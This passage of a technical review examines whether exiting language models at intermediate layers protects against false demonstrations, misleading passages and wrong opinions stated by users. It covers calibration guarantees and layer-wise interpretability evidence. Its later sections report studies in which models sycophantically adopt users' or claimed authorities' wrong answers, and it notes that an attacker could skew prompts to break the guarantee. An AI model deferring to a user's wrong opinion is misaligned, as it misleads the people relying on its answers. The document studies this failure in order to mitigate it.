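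Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, recommend another method, based on an upper confidence bound for the risk. On CALM's summarisation and question-answering tasks, it saved more layers than Learn-then-Test while giving the same guarantee, and the advantage was largest with 100 calibration items. But the method assumes that later exits do better on average, and false demonstrations can violate that assumption. Wynn and colleagues therefore use Learn-then-Test, whose guarantee holds even if raising the threshold sometimes increases the risk and sometimes reduces it.

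### Keeping credit for helpful context

Hoeffding's inequality in the form above needs losses between 0 and 1, but $d_\lambda$ can be −1. Schuster and colleagues dealt with negative losses by clipping them to zero. For a system that receives both good and bad context, this discards every case in which the context helped. Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss and the tolerance together. For a loss between $a$ and $b$, they compute

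$$d' = \frac{d-a}{b-a}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon-a}{b-a}$$

With $a=-1$ and $b=1$, these become $(d+1)/2$ and $(\epsilon+1)/2$. Because the same increasing linear transformation applies to both, the average of $d'$ is at most $\epsilon'$ exactly when the average of $d$ is at most $\epsilon$. A guarantee for the rescaled risk therefore also holds for the original risk.

Suppose a calibration set has 100 items and the tolerance is 0.05. The context spoils ten answers, rescues twelve and makes no difference to the other 78:

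| | Number of items | Original loss | Clipped loss | Rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context spoils the answer | 10 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| No difference | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Context rescues the answer | 12 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Tolerance | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The system is slightly more accurate than the zero-shot model, but clipping still gives an average of 0.10, twice the tolerance. If these proportions are typical, collecting more data won't help, because the true clipped risk is about 0.10. After rescaling, the average is 0.49 and the tolerance is 0.525, so this threshold passes if we look only at the average.

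The test also has to allow for chance, and 100 items are too few for that. The p-value is $e^{-2 \times 100 \times 0.035^2} \approx 0.78$, far above 0.1. With the same average, the threshold would pass once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 10}{2 \times 0.035^2} \approx 940$$

This requirement is for a single threshold, and it rises to about 2,160 items if the designer tests twenty thresholds with the Bonferroni correction. Wynn and colleagues use a sharper inequality, Hoeffding–Bentkus, with which about 700 items would be enough to accept the single threshold.

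These numbers are high partly because the Hoeffding bound allows for the worst case, in which every rescaled loss is either 0 or 1. In the example, 78 of the 100 losses are 0.5. With a normal approximation that uses the observed spread, about 75 items would be enough to accept the threshold, although the error rate is only approximately correct in a sample of that size. Jazbec and colleagues use a bound that takes the spread into account and remains valid in small samples. They also kept negative losses before Wynn and colleagues did, so Wynn and colleagues' method is new only in keeping them within Learn-then-Test. The two methods could probably be combined, since Learn-then-Test works with any valid p-value.

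Rescaling can require more data than clipping. For example, if a threshold is so strict that the system always falls back to the zero-shot answer, every loss is zero. With clipping, this threshold passes the Hoeffding–Bentkus test at a tolerance of 0.05 after 45 items. With rescaling, every loss becomes 0.5, and passing the same test takes about 1,300 items. This example is trivial because the system's answers are the zero-shot answers, but the same problem affects any threshold at which the context rarely changes the result. Rescaling is most useful when good context corrects many answers.

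### Labels, passages and fallbacks

Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight classification tasks: film reviews, financial news, three sets of tweets, news topics, question types and the toy task from *Overthinking the Truth*. The four models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and the LayerSkip versions of each, which have extra training to make their intermediate layers easier to read. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. In the main experiments, half of the prompts had correct demonstrations and the rest had demonstrations with permuted labels.

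The replacement labels were unrelated words, to guard against memorisation. In the news task, the prompt told the model to output "river" for world news, "stone" for sport, "cloud" for business and "chair" for science and technology. Because the instruction gives the rule, the prompt has a right answer even when its demonstrations break the rule. This improves on the "A" and "B" test by Halawi and colleagues, in which the model could learn the labels only from the demonstrations. The final layer still did worse than some earlier layers on all eight tasks when the demonstrations were false. However, the published curves for this result come from the LayerSkip version of Llama-3-8B, so the effect may be weaker in models without LayerSkip training.

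On most datasets and over a wide range of thresholds, early exit was more accurate than the full model when the demonstrations were false. On several datasets, some of those thresholds also kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations, even after allowing for sampling error. On others, thresholds that limited the harm from false demonstrations also lost part of the benefit from correct ones.

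Average risk stayed below the tolerance for every model and task tested. At a tolerance of 0.05, the rescaled method ran 53% fewer layers on average than the clipped one. The earliest exit is layer 16 of 32, so exiting early can't shorten a single pass by more than half. The clipped method must therefore often have run more than 32 layers, presumably because it ran the whole model with the context and then again without it. Wynn and colleagues report that clipping falls back to zero-shot much more often. The 53% saving is relative to the more cautious clipped method, and the saving over an ordinary full-depth run is smaller.

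They also tested longer answers, using T5-Large on SQuAD v2.0. Here they counted a passage as misleading if it didn't contain the answer. The dataset has no reference answers for questions paired with such passages, so they had GPT-5 write as many as five for each question. Scores on the misleading passages therefore depend on how good GPT-5's answers were, and some of the questions may have no clear answer at all, because they were written to be unanswerable from their passages.

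An answer of several tokens also needs a rule for when to fall back, because some tokens may reach the threshold while others don't. The researchers compared three rules:

| Fall back when | Result |
|---|---|
| Any token misses the threshold | Falls back every time, at any threshold above zero |
| Average confidence misses the threshold | Falls back about 80% of the time at 0.1 and 99% at 0.3 |
| Every token misses the threshold | Falls back on about 1–3% of questions |

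They chose the last rule, which keeps the whole answer if at least one token is confident. The system then fell back to the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the answerable ones. For the questions with misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better in 71% of the fallbacks.

The fallback also missed most of the answers it could have improved. At a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot answer would have been better on about 20% of the questions with misleading passages. The fallback was used on 3.0% of questions and helped in 71% of those cases, so it improved about 2% of the answers. If the thresholds are comparable, that is roughly one in ten of the answers it could have improved. In the rest, at least one token's confidence was high enough to keep an answer that was worse than the zero-shot one.

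### An average over prompts

The guarantee limits the average loss over all prompts, so gains on helpful prompts can offset losses on misleading ones. In the 100-item example, suppose that half the prompts were misleading, that all ten spoiled answers came from those, and that all twelve rescued answers came from the helpful half. The system would then be 20 points less accurate than the zero-shot model on misleading prompts and 24 points more accurate on helpful ones. The average loss would still be −0.02, and with enough data the threshold would pass.

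Rescaling makes this possible because it counts the rescued answers. Clipping gives more protection. If a share $h$ of the prompts is misleading and the clipped risk is at most $\epsilon$, the risk on misleading prompts alone can't exceed $\epsilon/h$, because gains on other prompts can't offset the losses. With a tolerance of 0.05, that limit is 0.10 if half the prompts are misleading, but 1 if one in twenty is, which gives no guarantee for those prompts. Wynn and colleagues recommend clipping where harmful prompts matter most, but also found cases where the clipped method exceeded the tolerance on misleading prompts.

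They argue that the two groups can't be treated separately because incoming prompts aren't labelled as misleading or helpful. But calibration could use such labels, because the researchers know which calibration prompts they corrupted. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to test several risks at once by taking the largest of their p-values. A designer could accept a threshold only if it passes on both the misleading and the helpful prompts, then apply it to every new prompt without classifying the prompt first. This would need enough calibration data of each kind, and on some tasks the only threshold to pass might be one that always falls back to zero-shot.

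The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Wynn and colleagues varied the share of misleading prompts from 5% to 90%, and the average risk stayed within the tolerance each time. But the calibration and test prompts always had the same mixture. Suppose the system in the example has a certified threshold for an even mixture, and the share of misleading prompts later rises. Its average loss becomes

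$$0.20h - 0.24(1-h)$$

which passes 0.05 when $h$ is about 0.66. The system would then be outside its tolerance, although nothing in the model or the threshold had changed.

An attacker could cause such a shift on purpose, by sending more false prompts or by writing ones that make a middle layer confident in the wrong answer. Prompts with ordinary mistakes may also differ from the calibration prompts, whose demonstrations were either all correct or all permuted. Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only on average and assumes unchanged data, and they warn that misusing the method could create a false sense of security.

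### Dropping the context instead

A system that ignores the context on every prompt has zero risk, so it meets any tolerance without calibration data. Its guarantee holds for each prompt, including those an attacker writes. Early exit therefore has to offer more than protection from false context, such as better answers when the context is good or less computation.

The guarantee allows the early-exit system to be less accurate than the zero-shot model by up to the tolerance, so it doesn't establish that early exit improves accuracy. Choosing the lowest accepted threshold, which saves the most computation, tends to use up some of that tolerance. To certify that the system is at least as accurate as the zero-shot model, the designer would have to set the tolerance to zero. In the 100-item example, showing that the rescaled average of 0.49 lies below 0.50 would then take about 11,500 items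 under the plain Hoeffding bound.

Early exit can still work better than dropping the context if few enough prompts are misleading (fewer than about 55% in the same example). The share is probably much lower in most deployments, but when it is low enough, running the full model with the context may work better than either method.

The usefulness of the demonstrations also matters. Correct demonstrations raised accuracy above zero-shot on every task with the replacement labels, but with the datasets' real labels the zero-shot model often did at least as well. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, though a model may just need little help to sort film reviews into "positive" and "negative". In either case, a user with a familiar task and ordinary labels would lose little by deleting doubtful examples.

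The comparison reverses when the prompt contains something the model could not have learned in training, such as the unknown operator in the experiments by Jiao and colleagues. The zero-shot answer is then a guess, which makes it a poor fallback, and guaranteeing that the system does nearly as well has little value.

Dropping the context is usually cheaper as well. A count of layers doesn't reflect this, because each layer has to process every token in the prompt. For a 60-token question with 800 tokens of demonstrations, a rough measure of cost is the number of layers times the number of tokens:

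| Procedure | Layers × tokens |
|---|---|
| Question alone, all 32 layers | 1,920 |
| Question and demonstrations, exit at layer 16 | 13,760 |
| Question and demonstrations, all 32 layers | 27,520 |
| No confident layer, then zero-shot | 29,440 |

Even the earliest exit takes about seven times as much computation as asking the question alone. But if the same demonstrations precede every question, the system can process them once and store their keys and values. With early exit, each new question then requires running only 60 tokens through 16 layers, which is half the computation of a zero-shot answer, apart from the extra attention to the stored demonstrations.

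The confidence fallback doesn't depend on early exit either. A system could run every layer with the context and drop the context whenever the final answer is uncertain. But this would fail on the film review, because the late layers assign a high probability to the copied label. Exiting at layer 16 returns "Negative" before those layers run, and keeps the context for other prompts where it helps.

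Dropping the context entirely is much less attractive when the context is a document. On answerable SQuAD questions, T5-Large did better without the passage than with early exit at a threshold of 0.5 only about 2.5% of the time. Always ignoring the passages would avoid the misleading ones, but the system would lose the source of most of its correct answers.

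## What deeper layers do with context in general

The late layers that copy false labels also run on every prompt with accurate context. If these layers generally use context to form the answer, exiting early weakens the influence of true context as well as false, and whether it helps depends on how reliable the context is. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from prompts without planted errors.

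### From common words to specific ones

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to decode every layer of four models as they predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the final layer. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80% of the very common tokens among its early predictions and nearly all of the rare ones.

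Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine" and attribute it to the first layers having little information. Those layers have had few chances to gather information from the passage through attention, and earlier research places a model's stored facts mostly in the middle MLPs. Without either source, the first layers' safest prediction is a common word, because the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

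Some of this pattern probably comes from the lens, which is trained to match the final layer's output. When a vector contains little information about that output, the lens's closest match is roughly the average frequency of each word. The logit lens, which is equivalent to an actual exit, gave mostly rare tokens in the same early layers. To check for bias, Gupta and colleagues trained another lens with "the" weighted a thousand times less than usual. "The" was still the second most common early prediction, so an imbalance in the training is unlikely to be the cause. But the 75% figure is still weaker evidence that the model predicts "the" at the first layer than that this layer contains little information about the passage.

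### Collecting the options, then choosing

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers gave each model four worked examples and a question, then tracked how highly each layer ranked the possible answers. On film reviews and MMLU's four-option questions, the valid answers usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the second half determined which ranked first. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers.

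They also ran an activation-patching test that doesn't rely on the lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer of an MMLU run. When they did this at an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter. At later layers it answered "positive" or "negative", although the remaining heads could still read the rest of the MMLU prompt. The change came at about the depth where the lens had shown only valid options in the top ranks. The two depths also matched in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B but not in Llama3-8B, which ranked "neutral", an invalid answer, among its top two for film reviews.

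This test locates the depth at which the set of possible answers becomes fixed, but not the depth at which the choice between "positive" and "negative" occurs, because either word counts as a film-review answer. The lens readings are therefore the only evidence that the choice comes later.

Swapped labels should mainly affect the choice between options, because a false label is still a valid option. In the film-review example, both label words would rank near the top by the middle of the model, and the heads that copy "Positive" would then push it above the other label. This agrees with the results for GPT-J, where accuracy under true and false labels separates about halfway through the model. Gupta and colleagues did not test false labels, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

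### Why "positive" can lead until the end

One of their results seems to conflict with the case for stopping early. On film reviews, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" first at every layer before the last. Yet Halawi and colleagues found a usable signal in the same model's middle layers, where accuracy with true labels and accuracy with false labels began to differ at layer 9.

The two studies measured different things. An average rank mostly reflects the model's bias toward one label across all reviews, whereas calibrated accuracy corrects for that bias. A middle layer can therefore rank "positive" first for every review and still separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. Later layers may help partly by reducing this bias or by strengthening the review-specific signal until it outweighs the bias.

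### Which words an exit would lose first

In early-exit experiments, Gupta and colleagues measured how often each layer's top prediction matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, words like "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so at about layer 20.

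Recalling facts also took many layers. For prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the researchers recorded the first layer at which each token of the answer became the model's top prediction. For one-token answers, this was about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. For longer answers, the first token took about 25 layers in both models. With three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. In "New York City", for example, "York" and "City" are easy to predict after "New".

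Early exit can therefore lose parametric knowledge as well as context. An exit at layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B might return some one-word facts, but it would rarely return the first token of a longer name. These figures cover only questions that the full model answered correctly, and the match rates count any answer that differs from the final one as a failure, even if it is better. They are a good guide to what early exit would lose on prompts without misleading context, but they don't measure how much it would help when the context is misleading.

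### More signs that context builds up with depth

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, compared the layers of 14 models with a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it, and with OPT-66B, a large language model that uses all the preceding text. They used the tuned lens to compute each layer's surprisal, $-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, and correlated it with the surprisal from the bigram model and from OPT-66B. Similarity to the bigram model fell steadily with depth ($r = -0.92$), while similarity to OPT-66B rose ($r = 0.95$).

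The rise partly results from the method, because the tuned lens learns to match the final layer, which already resembles other good language models. The fall is harder to explain that way, but it fits the structure of a transformer, since the residual stream at each position starts with only the current token. The researchers, who were mainly interested in human reading, found that earlier layers often predicted eye-movement times better than the final layer. They suggest this is because people read with limited memory and so use less context than a full model.

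"Context" in this comparison means all the text before the next word, including any question the user asks. A layer that still predicts mostly from the previous word makes little use of either the misleading examples or the question. The exit must therefore come late enough for the question to influence the prediction, and by then much of the false content may influence it too.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, by Hatua (2025), tests how context changes the sentiment of a sentence. Hatua built 8,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a phrase, such as "nice" and "not nice", and patched activations from one sentence into the other at each of GPT-2's twelve layers. A linear classifier on the final layer measured how much the sentiment changed. The last four layers accounted for 46% of the total effect, the middle four for 39% and the first four for 15%, although Hatua had expected the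 middle layers to matter most.

This is weak evidence that context enters late. The model has only 117 million parameters, and 43% of the kinds of change had their largest effect in the first four layers. Some of the "contextual" pairs only replace a positive word with a negative one, such as "incredible" with "abysmal", and these had their largest effect in the last layer. In a separate test with the same kind of replacement, Hatua patched only the position of the sentiment word and found the largest effects in the early layers. This is probably because the word's sentiment starts at its own position and then moves to the end of the sentence, so the layer with the largest effect depends on which position one patches.

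*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies how Gemma-2 2B uses worked examples in a prompt. It finds that the model first interprets the examples in light of one another, then combines their representations in the higher layers to identify the task. The first step may matter more when some of the examples are ambiguous.

### Context in the middle layers

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, put the peak earlier. They studied errors on ordinary benchmarks and asked why the model scored a wrong token above a right one. Their method traces the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the layers and assigns each internal vector a share of it.

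For 23 errors by Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, Tan and colleagues divided the score at the final position into contributions from three sources: that position itself, the first token of the prompt, which often attracts attention regardless of its content, and all the other tokens. When the first token was left out, the other tokens supplied about 27% of the score in the early layers, 51% in the middle ones and 49% in the late ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that context integration peaks in the middle. But a two-point difference across 23 errors is too small to establish a peak, and the figures are equally consistent with context entering throughout the second half. The sharpest changes between neighbouring layers also came late, mostly in the last eight.

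One of their examples resembles the pattern in false-label prompts. The user asks for two product names in double angle brackets and tells the model to repeat the request first. Qwen3-0.6B had already repeated it and should have continued with an opening bracket, but it wrote "First", apparently starting another sentence from the prompt. At layer 16, the contribution from the bracket tokens more than doubled and overtook that of "First". "First" then gained in layers 18, 20 and 23 and finished 5.25 logits ahead. These scores are traced back from the final output, so they don't show that exiting at layer 16 would have produced the bracket. Both candidates also came from the prompt, so the competition in the late layers was between two parts of the context rather than between context and parametric knowledge.

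In this study, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that a relevant token in the prompt had too little influence. For instance, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma in a travel plan after the user had forbidden commas. If exiting early weakens the influence of context, it would tend to make errors like this worse.

### Layers that can do without the context

Blocking attention to the context from some layer onwards is a more direct test of whether those layers need to read it. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) did this for translation between English and French in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*. They gave each model five example translations, blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, and measured translation quality.

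When the researchers blocked attention to the examples from the earliest layers onwards, the models translated hardly anything. Quality jumped when the block started around the middle layers, then levelled off with later starts. The LLaMA models could translate without further attention to the examples after roughly layer 13 to 18 of 32, depending on the direction of translation. BLOOM-3B reached that point at around layer 15 to 20 of 30, and GPT-Neo-2.7B at about layer 25 of 32. In the two models tested with different numbers of examples, the number hardly affected the depth.

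The late layers could do without the examples but still needed the sentence to be translated. When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the whole prompt, including that sentence, the models needed to attend to it until a much later layer, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never fully recovered their normal quality. A later version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, adds code generation and Llama 3.1 models and again finds a point after which the models no longer need to attend to the context.

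Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, altered the vectors at earlier positions while leaving the current position unchanged. In one test they replaced those vectors with noise at a chosen layer. In another they froze them, so that every later layer used the same version. All the models have 32 layers. The table gives the layer from which each change did little damage.

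| Task | Model | Frozen vectors | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | About 15 | About 20 to 25 |
| One-digit sums | Llemma-7B | 16 | Last 10% of layers |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B | About 20 | 25 to 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi-6B | 25 | Never |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 30 | Never |

On the capitals, they also replaced the vector for "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. Doing this in roughly the first two thirds of the layers changed the answer to "Paris", but in the last third the model still answered "Rome". By then, the necessary information about the country had already reached the position that produces the answer.

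Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. The results on capitals support this well, but those on sums and SQuAD less so. Skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy on the sums to chance, however late the skipping began. On SQuAD, where the answer is in the passage, Mistral-7B needed up-to-date vectors for the earlier tokens until almost the last layer, but Llama2-7B did slightly better than normal when its late layers read altered vectors. The passages were not misleading, so even reliable context can apparently do some harm in the last layers.

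In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary, that models with more layers use the extra depth for finer adjustments and don't necessarily compute anything new. They also cite earlier research in which probes improved quickly through the first half of a model and only marginally after that. One model they examined was an exception and used all its layers. Even small adjustments can be harmful, because a minor change can reverse the answer when "Positive" and "Negative" have nearly equal logits.

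### Needing context and using it

Some of this disagreement is about which layers count as middle or late. Tan and colleagues call layers 9 to 18 of 28 the middle. GPT-J's accuracy with true labels and its accuracy with false labels diverge between layers 13 and 14 of 28, and research on false labels usually calls all the layers after that point late. By either definition, much of the relevant context enters around the centre of the model.

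The experiments also test different things. Blocking attention when the context is accurate tests whether the late layers have to read the context again. They may read it anyway, with no visible effect when it only confirms an answer that is already ahead. When the context is false, the same reading can change the answer. With its late heads switched off, GPT-J lost about one point with correct labels and gained about ten with swapped ones. The late heads were therefore evidently reading the examples in both cases, even though the task didn't require it.

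Sia and colleagues' method might also be a better defence than an early exit. Blocking the late heads' attention to the examples would still let them attend to the question, whereas switching the heads off would not. But Sia and colleagues tested the method only with correct examples, and like an early exit, it would not undo what earlier layers had already picked up.

### Four combinations of memory and context

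Late layers incorporate true and false context in the same way, so the value of an early exit depends on whether the model would answer correctly from parametric knowledge and whether the context supports the right answer.

| Parametric answer | Context | Full model | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Usually right | Little change if the answer is already readable |
| Right | Wrong | Often wrong | Can recover the right answer |
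| Wrong | Right | Often right | Can bring back the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually wrong | Little to gain |

Early exit helps only in the second row and is most harmful in the third. In the first row, it can lower accuracy if it stops before the model has retrieved the fact or converted its answer into words.

The balance between the second and third rows has a simple form. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without context, and $b$ the share where the context supports the right answer. Both shares include the questions in the first row, which cancel when we subtract:

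$$P(\text{second row}) - P(\text{third row}) = a - b$$

If an early exit changes the answer equally often in the two rows, it raises accuracy when $a$ is greater than $b$, that is, when the model's own knowledge is more reliable than the context. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time without context, and an exit flips 40% of the answers in each row. Accuracy then rises by 12 points if the context is right for 60% of questions, but falls by 2 points if the context is right for 95%. The real rates may well differ between the rows, and the calculation ignores any losses in the first row.

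This explains why removing the late layers did little harm in the false-label experiments when the labels were correct. Models can largely sort film reviews or news topics without examples, so correct demonstrations mostly put a question in the first row, where the context adds little. Few questions fell in the third row, where removing the late layers would have done more harm. The translation results also suggest that the middle layers may already have picked up the useful information in the correct examples, such as which words to use as labels. In both cases, the small harm reflects the choice of tasks and is poor evidence that late layers contribute little to using good context in general.

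Jiao and colleagues' puzzles with an unknown operator are close to the opposite case. Without the examples, the models could only guess, but the examples usually indicated the right operator even when one was corrupted. Here $a$ is far below $b$, and most questions fall in the third row.

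## When the user states a wrong opinion

When a user states a wrong opinion, early exit helps only if some intermediate layer favours the right answer before the opinion takes effect. The approach looks promising here because researchers mostly study wrong opinions on questions that the model can answer correctly by itself, as it can with film reviews.

Five recent studies decoded the intermediate layers of models that had been given an opinion, but none measured how accurate the answers would be if the model stopped at one of those layers. Halawi and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues did measure accuracy after early exit, but for other kinds of misleading content. For sycophancy, the evidence for or against early exit therefore comes from lens curves and interventions inside the model.

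### A preference that never forms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models of similar size on MMLU questions, presented either alone or after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates overstate sycophancy in the strict sense, because they include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway.

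To follow the answer through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they applied the logit lens and rescaled the logits of the four options. If $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, its decision score is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. The leading option scores 1 and the last one 0. In the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage, with or without the opinion. The two conditions separated around layers 16 to 19 of 32. Without the opinion, the right answer pulled ahead, and with it, the user's answer did.

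The late split resembles the one under false demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues describe it as an override of learned knowledge. But they also observe that the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer when the opinion is in the prompt. In GPT-J, layer 16 was 10 points more accurate than the final layer under permuted labels, so the later layers had a more accurate answer to override. There is no sign in the Llama curves of a similar advantage for intermediate layers.

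The decision score is also a poor predictor of an exit's accuracy. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 produce the same scores as logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11, so a layer with almost no evidence for any option can score the same as a layer with strong evidence.

Wang and colleagues then patched activations in both directions at the "critical layer", which they define as the layer where the lens's output distributions with and without the opinion differ most. This definition differs from the one used for false demonstrations. Llama's critical layer was layer 32, the last one, although the paper elsewhere puts the peak around layer 23. Inserting the activation from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%.

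These results are weak evidence about where in the model the user's opinion changes the answer. Only the readout comes after the last layer, so whichever run supplies the vector at the answer position also determines the answer. The result would be the same for any error, even one that began in layer 3. Patching in the first half of the model, before the curves separate, would be more informative.

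### Where the hinted answer takes the lead

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested models on four-option medical licensing questions and added a hint after each one, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint attributed to a physician lowered accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student lowered accuracy much less.

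Wang and colleagues found that claimed expertise made almost no difference. Joswin and colleagues suggest this was because Wang's prompts described general competence, often in a field unrelated to the question, while their own named recognised ranks in the relevant profession.

The peak layer is defined as the earliest layer such that, in it and every later layer, the lens gives the physician's answer a probability at least 0.05 higher than the correct answer.

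| Model | Peak layer | Layers in the model | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 32 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 42 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 36 | 81% |

The peak comes just past the middle in one model and four fifths of the way through another, so no single relative depth would suit all three. Based on the table, layer 28 might be a good place to stop Qwen3-8B, since it comes after most of the computation and before the hint determines the answer, but this would work only if the right answer were already ahead there. Joswin and colleagues report that the curves with and without the hint are nearly the same before the peak layer, but this would also be true if neither run favoured any answer yet.

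*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for two of the three models. The study decoded both models on science questions with no opinion in the prompt. The lens gave the right answer an average probability among the four options of 0.23 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.21 at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, slightly less than the 0.25 expected from guessing. That probability first exceeded 0.4 one layer later in each model, at layers 17 and 28, which are also the peak layers in the table. The two studies used different questions, so the exact match may be partly luck. Still, the physician's answer seems to lead from the first layer where any answer is readable, so there seems to be no earlier layer where the right answer is ahead.

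Joswin and colleagues also tested how much of the hint's effect is already present at the peak layer. For each question that the physician's hint had flipped, they took the vector at the last position with the hint, subtracted the vector without it, and added the difference to a run without the hint. This amounts to activation patching, since

$$h_{\text{no hint}} + (h_{\text{hint}} - h_{\text{no hint}}) = h_{\text{hint}}$$

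Intervening at the peak layer changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted one, even though the later layers had no access to the hint text. Most of the hint's effect is therefore already present by the peak layer, and exiting there or later would keep it. Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, so subtracting a general "trust the physician" vector wouldn't be enough to remove the effect.

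Another test used probes that had been trained, on runs without a hint, to identify the correct letter. On questions where Gemma-2-9B followed the physician's hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the peak layer. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. Accuracy so far below the 25% expected from guessing suggests that the hinted letter has replaced the correct one in the representation. But these probes would also fail if the model had encoded the correct answer along a different direction, so the answer may still be present in a form they can't detect.

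### The opinion arrives before the answer

The logit lens can miss information that is present, so near-chance readings at layer 16 don't prove that the right answer is absent. Chen and colleagues tested this with three versions of each question. In their example, the right answer is option D, helium. The plain prompt contains only the question. The second version adds the user's belief that the answer is B, hydrogen. The third contains no opinion but swaps the two letters, so that helium becomes option B. The model answers D to the plain prompt. It answers B to the second version because of the user's opinion, and B to the third because B is now right.

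They kept only questions that the model answered correctly alone and got wrong with the opinion. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the final position with the one from the plain run. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain answer (D) minus the logit of the changed answer (B). The effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

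which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain run's preference. With the exchanged letters, the effect in Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. With the opinion, it began to rise at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before an answer does:

| Layers of Llama-3.1-8B | Has the opinion reached the final position? | What the lens reads there |
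|---|---|---|
| Up to about 11 | Hardly | No clear answer |
| About 12 to 16 | Yes | No clear answer |
| 17 onwards | Yes | Mostly the user's answer |

Early exit would need a stretch of layers with a readable answer and no opinion, and this model seems to have none.

The patch with exchanged letters is stronger evidence than the lens because it transfers everything at the final position, whether or not it can be decoded with the output matrix. Up to layer 16, the patch restored less than half of the difference on every question. The right letter is therefore probably not stored there at that point in a form that later layers use, though the test can't fully rule out a weak early answer that later layers overwrite. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same order of events, with answers becoming readable after layer 17 of 32 and layer 27 of 42, respectively.

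A few attention heads before layer 17 bring in the user's opinion. The sample contained only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave the user's answer, and patching four of these heads lowered that rate from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models the opinion was spread over more heads, but patching ten lowered the rate to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B.

These opinion heads differ from the false induction heads in GPT-J. None of the opinion heads met the standard criteria for heads that copy earlier tokens, and mostly the same heads responded when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. When Chen and colleagues transplanted an opinion head's output into an unrelated trivia question, it raised the probability of the original false answer only about a fifth as much as a late head's output did. They conclude that opinion heads carry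 a reference to the option the user prefers, and that later heads retrieve that option.

An exit at layer 16 would keep that reference and skip the heads that retrieve an answer. Switching off the late heads worked about as well as early exit in GPT-J, but it looks equally unpromising here. A late head's effect with the opinion correlated strongly with its effect with the exchanged letters ($r = 0.85$), so the heads that produce the user's answer are largely the ones that would otherwise produce the right one. The early heads are a better target, since zeroing a single one raised Llama's accuracy under the opinion by up to 44% and lowered its accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6%.

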